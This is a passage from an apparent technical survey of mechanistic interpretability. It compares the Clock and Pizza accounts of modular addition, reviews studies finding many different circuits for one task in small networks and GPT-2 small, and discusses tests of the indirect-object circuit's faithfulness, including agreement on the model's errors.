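Only 11 is in all three lists. A network adds up a score from each circle, and each score falls gradually with distance rather than cutting off sharply as these lists do. In the simplest version, a candidate m steps from the answer on a circle scores cos(360° × m/59) on that circle.

| Candidate | Steps of 4 from 11 | Steps of 7 | Steps of 20 | Total score |
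|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 15 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 1.86 |
| 18 | 13 | 1 | 21 | 0.56 |
| 31 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 1.94 |

Each wrong answer in the table is next to 11 on one circle but further away on the others. Of all the wrong answers, 31 and 50 tie for the highest score.

McCracken and colleagues estimated how many frequencies a network needs. With about ln n randomly chosen frequencies for a modulus n, or about four for a modulus of 59, the correct answer has an even chance of outscoring every other answer by more than 15% of the correct answer's score. In experiments with moduli up to several thousand, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in networks with constant attention, ordinary attention and no attention.

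The evidence that networks preferentially learn true cosets is mixed. Networks trained modulo 66 learned frequencies that share a factor with 66 more often than other frequencies. But among 100,000 networks trained modulo 91, frequencies that share a factor with 91 were no more common than the rest. McCracken and colleagues say this result led them to the approximate-coset account, which fits both findings. That account also fits nearly any neuron that follows a wave, which makes it widely applicable but hard to refute. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets.

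#### When two algorithms count as one

McCracken and colleagues compare their proposal to breadth-first search, a graph algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. They allow that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could carry out the shared algorithm. In this sense, the Clock and the Pizza can be the same algorithm even if one multiplies the inputs and the other adds them.

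They also refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: what problem a system solves, what procedure it follows, and how its parts carry out that procedure. In an appendix, they place their shared solution at the first level, whereas Zhong and colleagues had claimed a difference in procedure. Both claims can be true, so the May 2025 proposal does not refute the 2023 distinction.

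### Equal phases form a disc

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, made a stronger claim in December 2025. They argued that networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention follow the same algorithm and represent the inputs in the same way, and that the Clock does not arise naturally in training.

The paper's argument concerns the shape formed by the preactivations of all the first-layer neurons at one frequency. For each pair of inputs, these preactivations are the coordinates of one point, so addition modulo 59 gives 59² = 3,481 points. The paper's theorem specifies which shape these points form if all the neurons are simple.

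If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, each preactivation has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb)cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)sin φ

The two sums in brackets determine every neuron's preactivation, so the points lie in a plane. They form a disc because the two sums are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint.

If the phases are independent, the points have four coordinates: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. Each input moves around its own circle, and together the two circles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together flattens the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disc as a simplified version of the torus.

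The Clock would produce a circle with the coordinates cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The theorem excludes this circle because it assumes simple neurons, which do not contain the products of waves that these coordinates require. The theorem alone therefore cannot show that trained networks avoid the Clock. That conclusion depends on measurements of how closely real neurons match the simple form.

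### The 2023 networks re-examined

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the weights that Zhong and colleagues had released for Model A and Model B, and examined the neurons at one frequency in each network. Model B has ordinary attention and had served as the example of a Clock. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the preactivations, and the points formed a disc. In a network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side, four components explained about 25% each, as the theorem predicts for a torus.

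If Model B's neurons are simple, the 99% figure implies that their phases are nearly equal. When a simple neuron's phases differ by an angle Δ, a share sin²(Δ/2) of its variance falls outside the disc. A share of 1% corresponds to a difference of about 11°, which is less than two of the 59 steps around the circle.

The disc in Model B was surprising because nobody had reported one in a Clock network. Model B's neurons at that frequency were also most active when the two inputs were close together, a pattern researchers had associated with the Pizza.

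#### Phases and loops in newly trained networks

To find out how typical this was, the researchers trained many networks with one hidden layer. For each neuron, they recorded the centre of its activity and the pair of inputs that activated it most, which lies on the line a = b if the neuron's phases are equal. They compared the distributions of these measurements across architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical.

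A figure caption gives the distances between networks with constant and ordinary attention as 0.0237 for the strongest activation and 0.0181 for the centre, but a table in the appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210. Either way, the difference is small but statistically significant. Neurons in both kinds of network were concentrated near the line a = b, while those in networks with side-by-side embeddings were widely spread.

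The paper is also inconsistent about the number of networks. The main text describes 703 in total across four architectures, but two appendices describe 703 for each architecture, which would make 2,812. The larger number seems more likely because the appendices are more explicit and 703 is not divisible by four.

The researchers also counted loops in the shapes at each layer, using 100 seeds for each type of network with one, two or three layers. A disc has no loops, a circle has one and a torus has two.

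| Stage | Constant attention | Ordinary attention | Side-by-side embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | mostly discs | mostly discs | torus |
| Later layers | discs or circles | discs or circles, with fewer discs | circle |

The logits mostly formed circles. When the count suggested a disc, the cases the researchers checked by hand had a hole too small for the method to detect. For both attention types, the logits formed a ring of varying width instead of a thin circle, because they still depended somewhat on a − b. A corrected Pizza would give a similar shape. In the example above, the correction keeps the logit between 0.37 and about 0.71, so the points never reach the centre.

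### Does the same shape mean the same algorithm?

The re-analysis is strong evidence that Model B does not use the simplest version of the Clock. If the attention layer passed on only the sine and cosine of the summed angle, the preactivations would form a circle rather than a disc. The re-analysis is weaker evidence that Model B works the same way as Model A.

In the workshop abstract for *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues infer that the representations are equivalent because their geometry and topology are equivalent. But a loop count does not show how later weights use a shape, and a plot of the main components can hide a small but important signal. The paper itself reports that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain a wave in a + b as well as the simple waves, and it describes attention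 as a weak source of non-linearity.

A weak product term could still matter where the Pizza fails, which is when the two inputs are nearly opposite. A product term with 1% of the variance would be about a tenth of the typical size of the whole signal. When the inputs are 177° apart, the disc's signal falls to about 4% of its typical size, so the product term could be more than twice the disc's signal. Two networks could therefore have nearly identical discs and still handle such inputs differently.

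In Zhong and colleagues' circle-isolation test, only Model A failed at particular values of a − b, which suggests that Models A and B do differ in this way. A network that used only the disc should have failed as Model A did. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, and their account does not explain its result.

#### The 2023 measurements repeated

They recalculated gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, the two measurements Zhong and colleagues had used to separate the algorithms, using every combination of a, b and c instead of a random sample of 100. The table compares the resulting distances with those for the phases.

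| What the researchers compared | Constant and ordinary attention | Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the strongest activation | 0.034 | 0.199 |
| Centre of activity | 0.021 | 0.213 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 1.226 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.350 |

Gradient symmetricity still separated the two attention types well on average, though not in every case. The paper's table labels the difference very strong, while the accompanying text describes the distances as small.

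The proposed explanation is that both measurements mainly detect whether φ₁ and φ₂ differ. Networks with ordinary attention vary widely because neurons lie further from the line a = b in some networks than in others, and constant attention makes it harder for neurons to move away from that line. On this view, the measurements place networks on a continuous scale and do not identify separate algorithms.

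That may be true of many of the networks, but it does not fit Model B well. Model B's disc implies nearly equal phases, yet its gradient symmetricity was far below that of a pure Pizza. This may be because a gradient describes the response to small changes in any direction, including directions that do not lead towards another number's embedding. Ordinary attention could respond unevenly to those changes even if the network adds its actual inputs symmetrically. The low score is therefore compatible with a Pizza, but the circle isolation result is harder to reconcile with one.

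The same appendix concludes that networks with either type of attention are "far from vector addition", meaning far from networks that simply add the embeddings and pass the sum to an MLP layer. The main text, however, describes all three kinds of network as nearly the same. The two statements rely on different measurements, and the paper does not reconcile them.

#### One map with several routes

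Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also propose that every network approximates the same map, from the torus of input pairs to the circle of answers. Some architectures take a route through a disc, and others go directly. But this map is modular addition represented on circles, so any network with circular embeddings and circular outputs must approximate it to answer correctly. The shared map therefore does not show that the networks take the same route, which is what Zhong and colleagues had meant by an algorithm.

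Predictions based on the map also don't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) uses the map to predict that the most efficient ways to make a network fail would target the frequencies the network relies on, and reports experiments that confirm this. The Clock and the Pizza both lead to this prediction.

Another workshop abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues), claims more cautiously that both types of transformer contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. This is easier to defend than the claim that the Clock never occurs, but it leaves open how much each part contributes to the answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) still cites the Clock and the Pizza as evidence of multiple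 solutions, though it also cites the proposal that unifies them.

### An intervention on Model B

Since the re-analysis, the Clock and the Pizza have been rival explanations of the same weights, those of Model B. The dispute is over whether Model B's attention layer multiplies the two inputs' waves or mostly adds them.

Removing the product terms from Model B's preactivations would help decide between them. A Fourier transform over all 3,481 input pairs can split each preactivation exactly into waves in a, waves in b and products of the two. A researcher could delete the products, run the rest of the network and measure both the logits and the accuracy. They would have to repeat the experiment with a single circle, since the other circles could hide errors.

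If Model B relies on the Clock, removing the products should make its accuracy fall sharply, even with all the circles in place. If the products are irrelevant, its accuracy should not change, and an isolated circle should remain accurate at every value of a − b. A disc alone would be hard to reconcile with that result, so some other correction would have to be responsible.

An intermediate result is also plausible. Without the products, Model B might still answer most questions correctly, but an isolated circle might begin to fail when the two inputs were nearly opposite. Model B would then use the Pizza for most inputs and multiplication for those where the Pizza is weak, so neither the pure Clock nor the pure Pizza would fully describe it.

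The reverse experiment, deleting the separate waves and keeping the products, would be harder to interpret. The waves make up nearly all of the signal, and removing them would change which ReLU neurons are active, so the network might fail only because its neurons had left their normal range. Deleting the products would disturb the network much less. The substitution test by McCracken and colleagues came close to this experiment, but it used newly trained networks with all their circles intact and judged them mainly by accuracy.

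## Many circuits for one task, 2025–2026

Researchers worked out the Clock and the Pizza by hand, but automated searches can produce far more candidates. In 2025 and 2026, such searches found dozens of circuits for one task in GPT-2 small and hundreds of thousands of explanations for a single tiny network. These may all be separate mechanisms, in which case a network does the same job in many ways at once, or they may be many samples of one mechanism that differ because of the search.

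### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues describe two strategies for explaining a network. The "where-then-what" strategy finds a circuit that reproduces the network's answers, then works out what each part computes. The "what-then-where" strategy starts with an algorithm and searches the network for activations that carry the algorithm's intermediate values, as distributed alignment search does.

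They tried both strategies on the tiny XOR network. For the first, they started from the 85 circuits that gave perfect answers with the rest of the network deleted, and looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations. Often several gates matched. For example, a neuron might output 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are true. It computes OR if any output above 0.25 counts as "true", but AND if only outputs above 0.75 do. In total, the 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations.

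For the second strategy, the researchers needed formulas equivalent to XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They counted 56 short enough for such a network and tried two on this example. For both formulas, they found ways of assigning the intermediate values to neurons that gave an interchange accuracy of 100%, with 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had just one circuit interpretation. The counts for the first strategy are underestimates because the researchers checked only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

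Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models perform many tasks, so their number of explanations need not keep growing with size. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Joining any of these to the unchanged earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network.

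Some of these explanations hardly conflict. The example neuron signals how many inputs are true, and OR and AND each capture part of that. The 85 circuits are a more serious problem because they contain different neurons and connections, but they passed an easy test. The intact network may not rely on a circuit that gives the right answers when everything else is deleted. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They add that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

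### Twenty IOI circuits with eleven connections in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* took the question to GPT-2 small and deliberately searched for circuits that differed as much as possible. The search gives each of the model's 32,491 connections a score that determines how likely it is to stay in the circuit. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to minimise

L = L(fidelity) + λ₁L(sparsity) + λ₂L(completeness) + λ₃L(overlap)

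The first term rewards a circuit for doing the task, the second penalises its size, and the third rewards it if removing it breaks the model. The last term penalises any connection that an earlier circuit already uses. The researchers test each circuit while every connection outside it carries zero, and they call a circuit that works this way a sheaf. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right name is more probable than the other.

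| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Circuits A and B share 96 of the 2,351 connections found in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the overlap penalty, two searches with different seeds gave circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. A and B share 64% of the heads and layers found in either, so they differ mainly in how those components connect.

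The researchers then repeated the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they contained 7,382 different connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. The count of 11 exaggerates the disagreement, because even if every search had a 90% chance of finding each connection that mattered, only 12% of those connections would appear in all 20 circuits.

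### A three-connection circuit through an opposing head

The 11 shared connections can do most of the task. Run alone, they chose the right name on more than 90% of prompts. The researchers searched among them for the smallest circuit that still worked, and found a chain of three connections with an accuracy of 86.7%:

input → first MLP layer → value input of head 10.7 → output

This is surprising because head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers from the 2022 account. In the intact model, it attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit, so a circuit that depends on it should give "John" a higher logit than "Mary".

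The likely explanation is that in the circuit, unlike in the full model, the head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. The chain supplies only the value input, and nothing from the prompt reaches the head's queries or keys, so its attention scores are the same for every position. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. If the head suppresses each occurrence of a name equally strongly, it lowers "John" twice as much as "Mary", and "Mary" comes out ahead.

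This account is an inference from the wiring and from the copy suppression that McDougall and colleagues found in this head. It predicts that the three-connection circuit would do little better than chance if "Mary" also occurred twice. If it is right, the circuit finds the answer by counting names, using the head in a way the intact model does not. High accuracy under zero ablation would then show what the head's weights can do, but would be weak evidence of how GPT-2 small normally completes the prompt.

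The researchers also removed these connections from the full model. Removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Because they form a chain, a single cut closes the route, so the full model does not need it. Yet removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. The second cut must do some other damage, since the first had already closed the route. This accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model still distinguishes the names but usually ranks the wrong one higher.

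### Why removing one circuit disables the other

Removing circuit A from the model leaves 93% of circuit B in place, along with about 30,000 other connections. B can do the task perfectly by itself, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46%.

The most likely reason is that A and B depend on the same few connections. All 20 circuits in the larger experiment contain the three-connection chain, and deleting it lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the search could not use these three connections, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. A and B both reach 100%, so each probably contains at least part of the chain, and removing A would then disable B as well.

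Another possibility is interference. The other 30,000 connections are inactive when B runs alone, and they may overwhelm it when they are active. Running B alone without the 96 shared connections would help distinguish these explanations. A collapse in accuracy would mean that A and B depend on a common part, while accuracy near 100% would favor interference.

Under either explanation, B is not a second mechanism that can perform the task in the working model. This counts against the researchers' view that several independent circuits are already active during normal operation. Accuracy without A is also low partly because the search favors circuits whose removal breaks the model.

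The researchers did find circuits that avoid all three connections when they split the prompts by the order of the names. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If the correct name always comes first, as in the Mary prompt, a circuit can succeed by returning the first name without detecting any repetition. Likewise, it can return the second name if the correct one always comes second. These circuits are therefore not necessarily alternative ways of doing the original task.

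### How the test affects agreement

Two other experiments in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* show how much the number of different circuits depends on the test. One used ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. Between runs, the researchers changed only the order in which ACDC examined the heads within each layer. The other experiment ran Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep, from different seeds.

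| Search on the IOI task | In every circuit | In any circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, replacing values with those from another prompt | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| ACDC, replacing values with zero | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| Edge Pruning, trained to match the full output | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning, trained only to choose the right name | 35 | 644 | 5% |

Zero ablation and the two-way choice between names can therefore each reduce agreement sharply. Zero ablation puts the network in an abnormal state, where a head may do something it never does otherwise. The two-way choice constrains the circuit only loosely, because a circuit passes if it puts "Mary" ahead of "John" by a logit difference of 0.01, even if the full model's difference is 3.5, and even if both names rank far below "the".

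Matching the probability of every token in the vocabulary removes most of this freedom. The researchers instead attribute the higher agreement to the search, which they suggest then keeps connections needed for the model's output in general. These connections would be the same in every run and have little to do with IOI. Both effects may contribute, and the overlap figures cannot separate them.

The paper's proof that low-overlap circuits exist relies on the same freedom. It treats each circuit's outputs on a set of prompts as a list of rounded numbers. If there are more circuits than possible lists, at least two circuits must produce the same list. This works well when each prompt contributes a single number, such as the logit difference. The argument no longer guarantees a match if each prompt contributes a logit for every one of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. Even if each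 logit could take only two values, one prompt would have 2⁵⁰²⁵⁷ possible lists, far more than the 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible circuits. The counting also shows only that two circuits match each other, and the proof separately assumes that they match the full model.

### Circuits that look different but work interchangeably

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different connections also compute differently. In their main task, a model reads five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to repeat the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training text, which leaves the rule unchanged. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three separately generated datasets for each. They ran ACDC on each dataset with five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

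Most of the variation between circuits appeared even when the researchers repeated the search with new words from the same frequency band. In the four larger models, rare words produced larger circuits than common words did, and circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, which suggested some specialisation. But the difference in overlap was small. In the largest model, overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands.

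#### Transfer tests

The researchers then tested what the band-specific connections do. They started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. Connections specialized for rare words should improve accuracy most on rare words. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, a ratio of 97%. The lowest ratio, 81%, came from the smallest model, which performs the task poorly anyway.

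The band-specific connections are also replaceable. The strict core, which contains only the connections found in all five conditions, kept 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and a full circuit. Each search seems to choose from a pool of connections that can substitute for one another. Keeping only the connections that appear in every circuit discards much of that pool, which is another reason for caution about the 11 connections shared by the 20 IOI circuits.

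Internal values were also interchangeable between prompts. Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from another prompt, then checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

The result also depends on testing individual connections. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components, including those that the search rejected. In the largest model, doing this raised the strict core's accuracy by 85 percentage points, which would have made an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

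#### Could the tests detect two mechanisms?

Finding no difference would mean little if the tests could not detect one, so the table compares the Pythia results with those from the six small networks known to use different components for copying and recall. In these networks, a cue at the start of the prompt indicated which rule to follow.

| | Word frequency bands | Copying and recall |
|---|---|---|
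| Overlap within a condition | 38–79% | 79% |
| Overlap between conditions | 37–76% | 21% |
| Benefit to the other condition, relative to its own | 81–97% | −6% |

The tests clearly separate two rules that use different components, but they may not detect a smaller difference. In all five Pythia models, band-specific connections helped their own band 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others. Makou and colleagues think this advantage comes from the ablation method, because it disappeared with zero ablation. However, zero ablation brought the larger models' circuits close to complete failure, which could have hidden a small effect. The tests also do not cover specialisation by word position or inside a single head.

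The researchers repeated part of the experiment on the grammatical task of choosing between "is" and "are". The circuits again differed in their connections, and connections specific to one band gave other bands 94–99% of the benefit they gave that band. Rare words did not produce systematically larger circuits this time, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task.

### IOI circuits that disagree about individual prompts

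Mahale challenged this interpretation in August 2026, using GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Mahale wanted to find out whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Across 7,561 combinations of published settings that produced a circuit, the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect. Mahale concludes that these circuits are not interchangeable, so they cannot be samples of one mechanism.

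The circuits varied greatly in size, which makes both figures hard to interpret. A third of the combinations gave circuits with 10 connections, and more than a quarter gave circuits with 10,000. A 10-connection circuit and a 10,000-connection circuit can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the larger one contains the smaller one entirely. The least accurate group of circuits was right only 51% of the time, and circuits that perform at chance will disagree at random, whatever the model's mechanism is.

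Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for accurate circuits, but this is limited evidence that they use different mechanisms. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Kappa therefore mostly measures whether they make their few mistakes on the same prompts. The full model makes hardly any of these mistakes, so the mistakes come from what each circuit leaves out. Two circuits that left out different parts of the same mechanism would also fail on different prompts.

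Mahale's evidence that the conclusions are unstable is stronger. Among circuits of the same size, two combinations of settings gave different answers 27% of the time about whether the behaviour is mainly in early, middle or late layers. For random circuits of the same sizes, the figure was 38%. The searches therefore find something real about the model, but two careful researchers could still report different locations for the same behaviour.

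### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers can test every combination of parts in a language model if they first narrow the choice to a few. Yavuz selected twelve neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is "Scar". When Yavuz patched in the neurons' values from a simpler question about who the main character is, the models answered "Simba". It took four neurons to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba", seven for Gemma-3-1B and eight for Llama-3.2-1B.

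Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer far more often when the model was less confident. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an original logit difference below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data, so these counts may overstate the contrast.

The model's confidence would affect whether separate subsets of neurons can each reverse its answer. Suppose each of the twelve neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5. If the difference starts at 2, any five neurons can reverse the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If it starts at 4, reversing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, so separate subsets do not require separate mechanisms.

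Yavuz also tested whether the chosen neurons worked on other prompts. Rewording the question barely changed the ranking of the subsets, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On other two-step questions, patching the same neurons removed only 9–18% of the logit difference, compared with more than 150% on the question they were chosen for. The subsets are therefore tied to particular questions. But part of their effect is general disruption, because patching in values from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85–92% of the logit difference.

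### Tasks that may involve several mechanisms

Makou and colleagues chose tasks in which every prompt follows the same rule, but other tasks may be less uniform. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed that an ordinary search can return a single circuit that hides two mechanisms. They combined addition problems with prompts that list which object is in each of several boxes and ask for the contents of one. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than no circuit.

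| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does both tasks well, and 98% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Its scores alone would give no reason to suspect that it combines two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They changed the wording, complexity or type of content, for example by using three people in an IOI prompt instead of two. For each pair of variants, they tested whether the circuit found on one also worked on the other. Across four tasks and three models, they tested 136 pairs. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For IOI, the numbers were 3, 14 and 4.

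One-way transfer is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their largest Pythia model, where circuits from rarer words were right on 92% of prompts with more common words, but circuits from the more common words were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer ones. Their other tests still supported a single mechanism, and they attributed the asymmetry to the rare-word circuits being larger.

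The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence, although one control is missing. Rai and colleagues set their threshold for failure to allow for chance variation in the test prompts, but they did not measure how much a second search on the same variant would change the result. Makou and colleagues did measure this with their three datasets.

Makou and colleagues also describe work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The circuits formed families corresponding to different prompt templates. The same name mover could carry quite different internal signals in different families while playing the same general role. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues did not test whether one family's circuit works on another family's prompts. The families could therefore be separate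 mechanisms, or one mechanism whose signals vary with the wording.

### Many mechanisms or many samples of one

Overlap between circuits cannot settle this question, because it depends so much on the search method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two search methods on six tasks in five language models. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% on average, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56%.

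Transfer and removal tests are more informative when researchers use them together:

| What the circuits are | Each circuit on the other's inputs | Full model with one circuit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of one mechanism | Works | Fails on both sets of inputs |
| Mechanisms for different inputs | Fails | Fails only on that circuit's inputs |
| Parallel mechanisms for the same inputs | Works | Still works |

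The copying circuits in the Pythia models fit the first row. They worked on one another's inputs, and removing any one reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero. The copying and recall rules fit the second row. Circuits A and B in GPT-2 small were both found on the same kind of prompt, so testing whether they transfer reveals little about them. But the model failed when either one was removed, and parallel mechanisms should produce the opposite result.

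A removal test also needs a control, since removing important components can damage a model's performance on every task. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's circuit of attention heads and MLP layers hurt performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points for one search method and 5.4 for the other. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next.

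A fairer test of circuits A and B would replace A's values with values from other prompts rather than zeros, and check that the model can still do an unrelated task. If the model could also still choose the right name, B might be a parallel mechanism or only a backup. Measuring B's contribution in ordinary runs would help show which.

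## Testing the indirect-object circuit on errors and unfamiliar inputs, 2024–2026

The nearly disjoint circuits A and B predicted the right name on every prompt, but GPT-2 small gets slightly under 1% of ordinary IOI prompts wrong. A circuit that is always right must therefore differ from the model on those prompts, even if the difference hardly affects its average score. From 2024, several teams looked for such differences in the 26-head circuit of 2022. They began by varying the ablation and the prompts, and later examined the model's mistakes.

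### Four tests from 2024

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed that the circuit's score depends heavily on the method of ablation. The original score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. But the 2022 explanation also specifies which connections between heads matter, and at which words. When the researchers ablated only the connections that explanation leaves out, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Some other ablation methods gave scores below 0%.

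Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed strict statistical tests of whether a circuit performs like the model, contains everything relevant to the task and has no unnecessary connections. The IOI circuit failed all three tests. For example, removing about 20% of its connections hardly changed its faithfulness to the model. However, it still matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

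The circuit can also disagree with the model far more on single prompts than it does on average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, ran the circuit on a million pairs of prompts, taking the values for resampling from the second prompt in each pair. The KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's predictions, which is 0 when the two are identical, averaged 0.59 but reached 8.83. On one prompt, which mentions Alicia and Steven and ends "Steven gave a kiss to", the model's top prediction was "Alicia" and the circuit's was "Steven". The circuit did especially badly when the object given was a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to the object, which has no role in the three-step algorithm.

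The fourth test, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024), used prompts on which the algorithm should fail. These prompts repeated both names by adding words such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, which leaves the algorithm with no unrepeated name to output. The model's average logit difference fell from 3.48 on ordinary prompts to 2.12 on these, but the circuit's fell only from 3.12 to 2.72, so the circuit did better than the model on the altered prompts.

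The ablation caused this result by blocking every route into the duplicate-token heads except the one from the second "John", because the prompts used to find the circuit repeat no other name. The heads therefore cannot detect that "Mary" is also repeated, and the circuit suppresses only "John". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mainly to "John", which helps explain why the model usually gets these prompts right.

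Nainani and colleagues then restored ten connections from the second "Mary". The circuit's logit difference fell from 0.60 above the model's to 0.50 below it, at 1.62. The repair worked much better when "Mary" appeared three times. The original circuit's logit difference was then 1.95 above the model's, and a version with 20 restored connections was 0.25 below it.

### Agreement on errors

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used the model's errors to look for disagreements on ordinary prompts. They generated 100,000 IOI prompts, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. They then ran several circuits on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 that the model got right.

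A circuit's answer is whichever of the two names it gives the higher logit. Correct agreement is the proportion of the model's right answers that the circuit matches, and error agreement is the proportion of the model's wrong answers that it matches. Because an IOI prompt has only two candidate names, a circuit that does not match a wrong answer gives the right one.

A model's errors can help distinguish between circuits that agree on its correct answers. Two circuits can both return "Mary" for different reasons, because the task itself determines the right answer. But the details of GPT-2 small's computation determine which 1% of prompts it gets wrong, so a circuit can reproduce those errors reliably only if it captures what causes them. A program that always named the right person would agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts and reproduce none of its errors.

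The two measures have to be read together, because tossing a coin would reproduce half of the errors but only half of the correct choices.

Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit, which they call the manual circuit, and circuits found by three automated searches. Two of the searches, ACDC and Edge Pruning, were described earlier. The third, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Each search optimized for matching the model's full output, including on prompts the model got wrong. Faithfulness here is 1 if the circuit's average logit difference equals the model's and 0 if it equals an empty circuit's.

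| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Error agreement, mean ablation | Error agreement, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning (three seeds) | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 11.4% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, the four circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The manual circuit missed about 85% of the errors, which its faithfulness score of 0.956 does not reflect. The EAP-IG circuit matched the most errors, but it contains a fifth of the model's connections.

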